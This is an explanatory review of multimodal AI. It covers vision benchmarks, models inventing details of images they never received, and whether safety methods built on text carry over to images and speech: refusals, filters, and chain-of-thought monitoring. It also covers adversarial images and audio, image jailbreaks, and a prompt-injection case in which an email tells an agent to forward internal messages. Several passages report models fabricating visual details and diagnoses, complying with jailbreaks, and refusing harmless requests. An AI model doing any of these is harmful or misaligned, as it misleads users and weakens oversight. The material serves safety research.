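*BabyVision* (2026) tests this kind of basic perception with 388 questions that young children can answer with little or no language. The tasks include telling similar shapes apart, following a line through a tangle and counting stacked blocks. Adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports scores of 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The best model counted blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, while people made no mistakes. Gemini scored 83.3% at tracing lines through intersections, where most other models scored zero.

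Those results date from January, and newer models have probably improved on them. But all three models scored above 80% on MMMU-Pro, so their knowledge of university subjects was clearly stronger than their perception.

*ZeroBench* has 100 questions, chosen because the leading models of early 2025 could not answer them, so the first scores were zero by design. A year later, the best models answered 19% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts, but only 6% correctly in all five.

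### How much a model can answer without the image

Researchers can check whether a visual test requires vision by removing the images and asking the same questions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with six widely used tests and four leading models of late 2025. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro answered 772 of 1,730 questions correctly without the images. Each question has four options, so its result breaks down as follows:

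| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Expected from random guessing | 25.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro without images | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with images, in the Vals AI run | 87.5% |
| Difference that the images made | 42.9 points |

The model therefore scored about 20 points above chance from the text alone, and images added another 43. Twenty points is a lot for a test whose creators had tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer. Some questions give away the answer in their wording, and others may have leaked into the training data.

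Asadi and colleagues describe the result more harshly. They report that in every combination of model and test, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. That is true here, since 44.6 is more than 42.9, but the score without images includes lucky guesses as well as what the model got from the text. They also used 81.0% as Gemini's score with images, the figure in Google's launch table, which would reduce the gain to 36.4 points. That figure may not be comparable with a score on four-option questions without images, because MMMU-Pro also has a harder version with ten options.

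The paper's summary statistic has the same weakness. It is each model's score without the images divided by its score with them, and it averages 70–80%. But one of the six tests, on radiology images, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 75% with the images would keep two-thirds of that score by guessing at random.

The blind test is still a valuable control because it shows differences that normal scores don't. Without images, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 858 questions and Gemini 3 Pro answered 772, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower with images.

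A small text-only model provides the clearest evidence that a visual test can fail to measure vision. Researchers trained the three-billion-parameter model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. It then beat all the leading multimodal models on a held-out part of the same test, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the test's creators wrote the questions.

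One remedy is to delete the questions that models can answer without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had got right this way, which left 428 of the 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.8% on those. This method also removes many good questions, because if three models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 58% of the time. It also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4% on a microscopy test with five options, where guessing would average 20%. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned tests only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

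### Images that were never there

Asadi and colleagues sent models 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time instead of saying that the image was missing. The team calls this behavior a mirage. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the mirage rate to 90–100% for most models.

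Models can describe images they haven't been given. Without an image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked 200 times to diagnose each of several missing medical images, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease much more often than it reported a normal result. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which would call for urgent treatment.

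These requests went through the programming interfaces that other companies' software uses. The chat products detected the missing image more often, but a line listing one attachment was enough to remove this advantage. An upload can easily fail inside a larger system that still reports an attachment, and the person reading the final answer would have no sign of the failure.

Developers often look for test questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when it received the question with neither the image nor the instruction, so this check misses some of the flawed questions. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model acting as if it had an image draws on patterns that it does not use when guessing openly. They did not examine the model's internals, and the instruction to guess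 may have made it reason less carefully.

### Why training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the training objective. Take a model that uses the image $V$ and the question $Q$ as well as possible to predict the answer $A$, and another that does as well as possible from the question alone. The difference between their average losses is

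$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}}=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

the amount of information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green. A model that ignores the photograph and gives yellow a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of only 0.20 on questions about a banana's colour. If a cup is equally often to the left and to the right of a plate, ignoring the photograph costs 0.69. The small penalty for ignoring the image when the answer is predictable may also contribute to the vision laziness described earlier.

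Ordinary training data contains no questions with a missing or wrong image, so the model never learns how to handle them. To address this, Ahmed and colleagues first trained the layer connecting the encoder to the language model to match questions with their images. They then showed the model each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image of another type. The model had to answer when the image was correct and decline otherwise.

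After training, the rate of mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten open models. Teaching the models to refuse in general did not have this effect. The remaining failures were mostly on wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's chest X-ray, which is the mistake a doctor would find hardest to catch. One model, trained four times with different random seeds, also wrongly declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose images were fine, depending on the seed.

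### Reasoning in words, crops and drawings

A model can reason about an image by describing it in text and working from the description. Vals AI tested several models on MMMU-Pro with and without extended reasoning:

| Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 63.4% | 72.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.5% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, September 2025 | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.1% | 83.0% |

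The gains were smaller for the stronger models. Vals AI told every model to think step by step, so the results compare long reasoning with short reasoning. The questions also require knowledge of physics or medicine, and the extra reasoning may have helped with that more than with interpreting the picture. Reasoning in words is poorly suited to other tasks, such as following one line through a tangle, because it is hard to describe the line's path without having already traced it.

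OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate images while reasoning. This helps because most systems shrink large images. If a sign is 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, shrinking the photograph to Gemma 3's 896 pixels leaves the sign 22 pixels wide. Each token covers a width of 56 pixels, so the sign takes up less than half the width of one token. In a crop 896 pixels wide, the sign stays 100 pixels wide. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs. That was far better than OpenAI's earlier models, but o3 also differed from them in other ways, so its image tools may not explain all of the improvement.

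*Visual Sketchpad* (Hu et al., 2024) compared GPT-4o with and without tools for drawing lines, boxes and marks on an image and enlarging parts of it. With the tools, the model did 12.7% better on average on mathematics tasks such as geometry, and 8.6% better on vision tasks.

Drawing can also help models answer questions posed in text. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024), Menon, Zemel and Vondrick had GPT-4o write code to draw a picture and then look at the result. On tasks such as recognising shapes made of text characters, this reached up to 92% accuracy in settings where step-by-step reasoning in words failed badly, sometimes scoring zero. Code works well for shapes that the model can specify exactly, but tracing a tangled line in a photograph would require generating an image. *BabyVision* includes a version of its test that models answer by drawing. The video model Veo 3 beat Gemini 2.5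 Pro on larger mazes, which is somewhat encouraging for this approach.

### Where the failures come from

If cropping fixes a mistake, the model could reason about the detail but did not receive it clearly. The image encoder can lose information even at full resolution. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of visibly different photographs that CLIP turns into nearly the same vector, such as a dog facing left and a dog facing right. Models built on CLIP often answered questions about these pairs wrongly, and adding a second encoder, trained on images alone, improved their answers.

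In other cases the encoder has the information and the language model fails to use it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared whole multimodal models with simple readouts from the same encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between two photographs. The readouts did far better, while the whole models fell to near chance on some tasks. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder. These were fairly small open models, so the results may be different for GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4.

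Mirages also come mainly from the language model. Ahmed and colleagues reduced them sharply without changing the encoder, so the encoder's output must already have contained enough information to tell most wrong images from right ones.

Models are most likely to fail at reasoning on questions with several steps. ZeroBench has 100 main questions and 334 easier subquestions, which are roughly the steps needed to answer the main ones. In the original results, o1 pro answered 22.4% of the subquestions correctly and none of the main questions. If each main question takes about 3.3 steps and errors are independent, a model with that accuracy at each step would be expected to solve less than 1% of the main questions. A score of zero is therefore compatible with some ability at each step, and modest improvements in perception could raise such scores quickly.

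Spatial reasoning is no longer an obvious weakness when the input is clean. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI. That test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games on grids of coloured cells, which a program can give to a model as numbers rather than as an image. The strongest models' remaining mistakes on simple pictures therefore probably come more from misreading the image than from faulty reasoning about it.

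## Whether safety methods built for text carry over

Developers worked out most of their safety methods on text-only models. They train a model to decline harmful requests, run separate filters on its inputs and outputs, and read the reasoning it writes before it answers. A multimodal model also takes in pictures and sound, which these methods may not cover.

### Refusals learned from text

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. If the model began as a language model, those first examples were all text. The training links refusal to certain patterns in the network's internal vectors. An image encoder converts a photograph into vectors that may not produce those patterns, even if the photograph means the same as a written request the model would refuse.

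Adding vision can also make a language model less likely to refuse harmful written requests. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained language model with 7 billion parameters. They used captions and questions about pictures to teach it to handle images, after automatically filtering unsafe text and images out of the training data. The share of harmful answers rose from 10.4% to 54.4% on written safety tests, and was 96.2% on tests with images. The model's other language abilities hardly changed.

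Because the data was filtered, Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of refusals to the adaptation itself. They suspected layers 6 to 14, which earlier work had linked to recognising malicious requests. Freezing those layers during visual training preserved more of the refusals, but freezing later layers did not. The benefit was mostly on written requests, which suggests that the original refusals depended on text.

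More recent models refuse written requests much more reliably. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, combining 472 harmful requests with different pictures and different written questions. When the request was written and had no picture, the models refused between 79% and nearly 100% of the time. Adding a picture usually made little difference. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose requests that models tend to refuse in writing.

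The results were much less consistent when the written question was neutral and only the picture carried the harmful meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% for ordinary pictures, and from 62% to 100% for pictures that contained the request as text. Li and colleagues conclude that text triggers refusals, even when it appears inside an image. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since a picture of an activity expresses a request less clearly than a sentence does, and some of the answers may have been harmless.

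A new version of a model can also be less safe with images than the previous one. According to AiNews' *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Raises Safety Concerns in AI Testing*, Google found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than its predecessor on text safety and 9.6% worse on image safety. The more recent *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports changes of less than half a percentage point on both. Google measures text and image safety separately, which lets it notice such differences.

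### Repairs and needless refusals

Lee and colleagues tried to restore the refusals with safety examples that included images. They either mixed these into the visual training or added them afterwards:

| Version of the model | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, images | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before visual training | 10.4% | – | 68.0% |
| After visual training | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
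| Safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| Safety examples afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Adding the examples afterwards almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then declined nearly three-quarters of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original language model already declined 68% of them, so the increase over that model was small.

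The average score on visual tests also fell, from 64.3 to 42.3. Nearly all of the drop came from one of the three tests, MME, where the score fell from 61.2 to 2.0. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would have scored far higher. The model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, which is easier to fix than a real loss of visual ability.

Safety training on text alone did little to reduce harmful answers to images. The researchers trained another model, Tulu 2, on pairs of answers with the safer one marked. Text-only pairs reduced harmful answers to text from 64.7% to 40.9%, but harmful answers to images only from 95.4% to 90.8%. Pairs that included images reduced the rates to 19.5% for text and 14.0% for images, but raised needless refusals from 14.4% to 42.0%.

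*VLSBench* (2024) reports the opposite, that simple fine-tuning on text is enough to solve the common image-safety tests. It attributes this to the written question, which in many of these tests already reveals the danger. A model can therefore do well on such a test without recognising anything dangerous in the picture. The training method may also matter, since both studies used one of these tests, MM-SafetyBench. VLSBench's text training used direct examples of safe answers, whereas Lee and colleagues used comparisons between answers.

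The repair that Lee and colleagues prefer needs no further training. They took the parameters of the very safe model, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$, and those of a version trained further on visual conversations, $\theta_{\text{visual}}$, and averaged them:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{visual}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.4$, the merged model was about as safe as the first model and kept most of the second model's visual ability. However, the combined score used to choose $\alpha$ did not count needless refusals.

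Needless refusals are still a common side effect. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) found that existing safety training for multimodal reasoning models, which uses correct responses supplied by a teacher, can greatly increase refusals of borderline questions. It proposes a method guided by the model itself that gives a better balance. *CSR-Bench* (2026) tests for the problem with 296 harmless pairs of images and text, including violent idioms, professional jargon and questions about sensitive history.

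Some repairs affect harmful requests much more than harmless ones. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how close a model's internal state was to the states that normally precede a refusal. The paper's training method raised this measure from 0.08 to 0.49 for harmful requests to locate something in an image, but only from 0.04 to 0.11 for harmless ones. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

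### Spoken requests

Refusals carry over to speech better than to pictures. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VoxSafeBench*, gave six speech models the same harmful requests in writing and as audio. Without attempts to trick them, the open models and GPT-4o-Audio all refused more than 91% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests in writing and 92.1% in clear speech.

Safety methods built for text can carry over to speech, probably because speech contains the same words, so an audio encoder can pass on something close to what the language model would have received in writing. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Using the text model alone, the study identified a direction (a particular combination of the numbers in a vector) that separated harmful from harmless requests. The same direction also affected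 refusals in the full audio model, which had apparently inherited its refusal behavior from the text model. The harmful and harmless requests also differed in form, so the direction may not represent harmfulness itself.

Privacy carried over less well in some models. When asked to repeat, format or save a credential such as an account number, Gemini 3 Pro restated it 23.9% of the time if the request was written and 77.7% if it was clearly spoken. Wang and colleagues count every restatement as a leak, although people who dictate their own account number may want to hear it back. That possibility doesn't explain why the model restated credentials so much more often in speech than in writing. The open models leaked slightly less in speech, so spoken requests don't always increase leaks.

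When OpenAI introduced live voice in 2024, it found anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made GPT-4o's safety training less reliable. The evidence is reported in a passage of the model's system card quoted by the site ConductAtlas.

### Harm that exists only in combination

Suppose someone photographs a pedestrian crossing and asks, "Can I cross now?" The question and the photograph are both harmless, but if the light is red, answering yes could get the person hurt. Refusal training on written requests cannot cover this case because the text alone gives no reason to refuse.

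*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a test of such cases. It has 167 cases written by people and 102 that people selected and edited from a model's suggestions. For the second set, the researchers began with 2,000 images and got 1,019 questions, only a tenth of which were usable. Commercial safety filters rated about 95% of the inputs as safe, as intended. Of 15 models, 13 gave safe answers less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so 53% of the time.

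Ordinary refusals help little here. When Lee and colleagues mixed safety examples into visual training, 39.5% of the resulting model's answers on SIUO were harmful, though it gave almost no harmful answers on two other image-safety tests. Adding the examples after visual training reduced the SIUO rate to 7.2%, but the version with that rate refused most harmless questions.

A model could fail on these cases because it misreads the picture or because it does not connect the picture with the question. Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They made 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in a small region, such as a traffic light that changes colour. The models judged whether each picture and question were safe together, and separately answered a question about the detail, such as "Is the traffic light red?"

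| Out of 60 pairs | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail identified in both pictures | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety judged correctly for both pictures | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe pictures judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, detail identified in the unsafe picture | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe pictures judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe picture to be safe, it identified the dangerous detail when asked about it, so most of these errors didn't come from an inability to see the detail. But the question tells the model what to look for, and noticing a hazard such as a red light without being asked is harder. Gemma missed the fewest hazards, but it also called more than a third of the safe pictures unsafe.

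Sound can also change the meaning of harmless words. In one *VoxSafeBench* test, a child's voice asks how to use a power drill. A model should give an adult instructions but tell a child that an adult needs to help. GPT-4o-Audio gave the child direct instructions in every case of this kind, and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 59.5%. The researchers had told the models beforehand that the speaker's voice might matter. When they wrote "The speaker is a child" into the text instead, the best of three language models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The models with the strongest results could usually identify such cues when asked directly, just as the image models could identify the red light.

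These results come from models now roughly one to three years old. OpenAI says Astra's improvements extend to serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. Such cases resemble combined harms, but they may also involve only text.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter is a separate model that checks what enters or leaves the main one. A typical image filter runs the picture through an encoder and gives it a probability for each kind of forbidden content. If any probability is above a threshold, the system blocks the picture. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a filter of this type with 4 billion parameters, tested on about 500 examples each for sexual content, dangerous content and violence.

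According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first decides whether the request breaks the rules. A second model, trained to reason about text and images together, then checks everything that goes into the image generator, and later checks the finished picture before the user receives it.

The company tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, 77.0% of attempts produced an acceptable picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that reached the user. If everything the filters blocked was forbidden, they caught about 95% of violations.

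On the same assumption, the filters caught 99% of sexual images but only 78% of those in the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. A sexual image is usually recognisable from its content alone, but whether a picture helps someone commit a crime often depends on what it is for. OpenAI used only prompts meant to cause violations, so the test does not measure how often the filters block harmless pictures.

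Filters have the most trouble with harm that arises in combination. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tested four commercial filters and several general-purpose models on sets of pictures, joined into one image, that are individually harmless. Some of the sets are harmful as a whole:

| Checker | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Guardrails | 10.5% | 4.9% |
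| OpenAI Omni | 16.4% | 3.5% |
| Baidu ICR | 22.0% | 3.5% |
| Tencent IMS | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% | 9.8% |

The general-purpose models caught far more, presumably because they can work out what the pictures mean together. But running one as a filter adds a second large model to every request. False alarms would also be a serious problem. If one set in a thousand were harmful, Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag about 137 harmless sets for each harmful one it caught. The ratio should be lower for ordinary uploads, because the harmless sets in this test were made to resemble the harmful ones.

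Every check also takes time. A short delay is acceptable for a picture that takes several seconds to generate, and the final check cannot start until the picture exists. The same delay is much less acceptable in live conversation, where GPT-4o began its spoken replies after about a third of a second on average.

At 150 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes four seconds to say. A filter that waited for the whole sentence would make the pause before a reply about thirteen times as long. If the filter instead lets the speech through and interrupts when it finds a problem, the user may already have heard the important part. If the model generates speech faster than it plays, the filter can work a little ahead of the playback, but it has almost no lead at the start of a reply.

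OpenAI adapted its existing text filter for GPT-4o's voice mode, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures*. The filter checked transcripts of what the user and the model said, and stopped the reply if it found harmful language. This reuses a text method efficiently, but a transcript does not show whether the speaker is a child or whether other people are listening.

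### Reading a model's reasoning

People or other models can read a model's chain of thought for signs of deception or harmful plans. This only works if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The reasoning of text-only models is not always faithful. When a model is given an image, its reasoning may also fail to reflect what the image shows.

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) found that models can reach the right answer through reasoning steps that misdescribe the image. Its method separates the steps that describe the image from those that draw conclusions, and uses another model to check each description against the image. The original model then rewrites any description that fails. This reduced the number of false descriptions without making the final answers less accurate. However, an accurate description does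 not prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) studied that second problem in models whose reasoning combines text with pieces of the image. The models made little use of the visual evidence in their reasoning. A reader might assume that an enlarged crop of a road sign had determined the answer when it had almost no effect.

A third experiment tested whether models use the image to correct their own text. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed one false statement about the picture at the start of the model's reasoning, using ten open models and 3,000 questions. On photographs of natural scenes that the models could otherwise interpret correctly, accuracy was 94% after a meaningless opening sentence and 50% after a false one. When the evidence was a text instead of an image, the models answered correctly 86% of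 the time despite the false statement.

The models kept attending to the image, but their reasoning almost never questioned the false statement. The written reasoning clearly influenced the answer, which is partly good news for oversight. But a monitor that reads only the text could still miss the error, since everything after the false statement may follow logically from it. The monitor would also need to see the image and interpret it more reliably than the model it was checking.

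Reasoning in drawings or internal vectors is even harder to monitor. A person can look at a drawing, but a program cannot search it for a suspicious phrase, and it may be unclear which of its features mattered to the reasoning. People cannot interpret internal vectors without special tools. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

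### Finding shared concepts inside the network

Interpretability research examines the internal vectors directly. One of its main methods is activation patching, which Tarzjani and colleagues used on their pairs of pictures. They ran the model on the unsafe picture, but replaced some of its internal vectors with those from the safe picture. If the model's verdict changed, those vectors carried the information that decided it. Let $P_s$ and $P_u$ be the probability of a "safe" verdict for the safe and unsafe pictures, and $\tilde P$ the probability after the replacement. The recovery is

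$$R=\frac{\tilde P-P_u}{P_s-P_u}.$$

If the model rates the green light as safe with probability 0.9 and the red light with probability 0.1, and the replacement raises the red light's probability to 0.7, the recovery is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

In the early layers, the information was in the part of the image that differed. In the middle layers it was in the text after the image, and in the later layers in the last token before the answer. The model missed hazards, even though it had identified them, mainly because too little information passed from the image to the text. When Tarzjani and colleagues strengthened the attention between the image and the text, the models recognised 32 of 59 hazards they had missed. Four other methods each recovered at most 18.

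The study also compared these pictures with pairs of questions that differed in one word. A single direction in the model's internal vectors largely determined the safety verdict for both. A direction calculated from the picture pairs could change the verdicts on the question pairs, and vice versa. The model therefore represents danger in pictures and danger in words in much the same way when it reaches its verdict.

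Li and colleagues seem to disagree. They searched for individual neurons, single numbers inside the network, that caused refusals. For written requests they found 48 to 130 in each model, and switching these off lowered refusals by 43 percentage points on average. For harmful pictures they found at most nine, and these had no consistent effect on new images. They concluded that the mechanism for refusing harmful pictures is spread widely across the network.

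The two findings are compatible if a model recognises harmful content differently in text and images but uses some of the same machinery to act on it. Li and colleagues also found some evidence for this, since switching off the neurons they had identified with written requests lowered refusals by 20 points even when only the picture was harmful. But the experiments also differ in that Tarzjani and colleagues asked the models directly whether something was safe, while Li and colleagues recorded whether the models refused without being asked for a verdict.

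Such tools can also show why a model declined to answer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) found that evidence from an image can still be present inside a model when safety training steers it towards a refusal. A developer who knew this would correct the refusal training rather than the model's vision. But finding information inside a network does not prove that the network uses it. In the audio-model study, the difference between harmful and harmless requests was detectable in an early layer, yet removing it there had little effect on refusals.

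### Where joint training might help

If a picture of something and the word for it activate the same internal concept, a rule learned in text could also apply to the picture. Joint training might encourage such shared concepts, and developers would then need fewer safety examples with images. *One Anchor for All* (2026) tries to use such sharing in existing models by basing safety training on neurons linked to safety across several languages and both text and images.

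Joint training also avoids the damage that Lee and colleagues measured, because the visual training comes before the refusal training and so cannot erase it. Developers who add vision to a finished language model can get the same protection by repeating the safety training afterwards, though this also causes the needless refusals described above.

Jointly trained models have not yet been shown to refuse harmful pictures more reliably. Four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested were released as natively multimodal. When given a harmful picture with a neutral question, these four refused 61% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the six that started as language models. Rates among the four ranged from 10% to 93%, so their average is weak evidence about the effect of joint training. In both groups, refusals of written requests were much easier to trace to particular neurons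 than refusals of pictures.

None of these studies ran a fair test. That would require training two models on the same data, one on text and images together and one with images added late, giving both the same text-only refusal training, and comparing how often they refuse harmful pictures.

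## Images and sound made to mislead a model

Safety training can fail on ordinary pictures and recordings, and it fails more often when someone has designed the input to defeat it. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misreads it or misbehaves. Images and sound give attackers much more room to make such changes than text does.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so replacing one usually produces a visibly different word, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "dog". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, each on a scale from 0 to 255, and a person would hardly notice if all of them moved by a few steps. If each can move up to eight steps either way, it has 17 possible values, which gives about $10^{185{,}000}$ versions of the image that look nearly the same. By comparison, thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000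 allow $10^{150}$ combinations, almost all of them gibberish.

How small changes add up matters more than the number of versions. Suppose an image has 150,000 brightness values, and changing each one can shift some score inside the network by 0.0001. Random noise raises the score in some places and lowers it in others, so the total shift is typically about 0.04. If all the changes push the same way, the total is 15. A network can therefore work well on grainy images from a cheap camera and still fail on a faint pattern chosen to mislead it.

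The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) points out that chat models also give attackers a wider range of outcomes to aim for. An image classifier can only return a wrong label, but a chat model can produce almost any text, and an agent can act on it.

### What robustness means

Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the input $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of acceptable outputs. The model is robust at $x$, within a bound $\varepsilon$, if

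$$f(x+\delta)\in A(x)\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. For a photograph of a stop sign, $A(x)$ might contain every accurate description of it. For a harmful request that comes with a picture, it might contain every refusal.

Robustness is very hard to establish because it has to hold for every image. One bad image disproves it, even after a million harmless ones. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a version of this problem with text in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They used brute force to find inputs that made a model misbehave, then tried the best text attacks of the time on the same cases. The attacks failed even though working inputs were known to exist, so their failure was not evidence that a model was safe.

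The definition also covers only small changes. A readable sentence pasted into a photograph changes some pixels a great deal, so a model could be perfectly robust at $\varepsilon=8$ and still follow an instruction written that way.

### Altered images against refusals

Carlini and colleagues also tested two text attacks on Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid toxic language. These succeeded between 0% and 8% of the time, but altered images easily made open models of the same period produce toxic text. The researchers counted an output as toxic if it contained a chosen word, such as a swear word, which is much milder than dangerous instructions.

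They suspected that text attacks would catch up, and this happened within the year. Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to develop strings of text that also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. The gap in 2023 was therefore at least partly due to weak text attacks.

### Whether an altered image works on other models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' parameters secret, so an attacker would have to prepare an image on an open model and hope that it also works on the secret one. Researchers also call this effect transfer, but it is unrelated to transfer between kinds of training data.

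*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse. These images always worked on the model they were made for, and safety training of the underlying language model didn't make jailbreaking take noticeably longer. The images had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same image encoder or language model. An image made to work on eight models succeeded on all eight and on none outside the group.

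The attack transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from the same parameters and one received extra training data, the image produced a harmfulness score of 87.5% on the first and raised the second's score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Using eight closely related models, the researchers could reach nearly the maximum score on most of the others in the family.

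Schaeffer and colleagues failed to find misleading images that transfer broadly between models, but they don't claim that none exist. Their result is good news for a company that trains its own model and keeps it secret. A company that lightly adapts a public model has less protection, because anyone can download closely related models.

A 2025 paper by Zhaoyi Li and colleagues, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, did find strong transfer, but for a different goal. Its altered images made GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe things that were not in the picture, with success rates above 90% by the paper's own measure. The two results are compatible. Many image encoders learn similar features from similar captioned photographs, so a pattern that misleads one may well mislead another. Breaking a refusal also requires a particular effect on the language model, and language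 models probably differ more in how they refuse. An agent that shops or files insurance claims could do harm by misreading a photograph, even if it still refused harmful requests. Neither experiment tested the models of late 2026, which may be more robust.

### Altered sound

Ten seconds of speech recorded at 16,000 readings a second contain 160,000 values, about as many as the small image above. In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed them as any phrase the researchers chose. The altered recordings were more than 99.9% similar to the originals. They stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, because the room and the microphone changed the signal. Other researchers later made some that still worked after being replayed and re-recorded.

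Voice assistants also have a simpler weakness, since they may pick up speech from a television or another person in the room. An assistant that works from a transcript may not be able to tell whose words are instructions. This concerns Google's models and specialised voice systems more than the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, which do not accept audio.

### Instructions on the screen

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a user asks an agent only to summarize an inbox, but hidden text in one email tells it to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the agent forwards them as though the user had requested it. Any agent that can both read private data and take actions is exposed to this kind of attack.

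The weakness arises because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all enter the network as one sequence of vectors. Special tokens can mark where each part begins, but the network learns how to treat the parts only from examples, and nothing in a Transformer forces it to treat a web page as information rather than as instructions to follow.

Models have learned to read text in pictures, so a sentence in a screenshot can affect a model much as a typed one does. Li, Zhang and colleagues' refusal experiments are consistent with this, since models refused harmful pictures more reliably when the request appeared in them as text.

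An agent that operates a computer takes a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and repeats. Many of the screenshots contain text written by strangers, such as product reviews, advertisements and file names. The agent can't ignore text in images because it needs to read buttons and warnings.

### How often attacks on agents succeed

Anthropic's card, dated 1 September 2026, has the most detailed results. The attacker could adapt to the scenarios in the coding and screen tests, while the browser test used attacks that people had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

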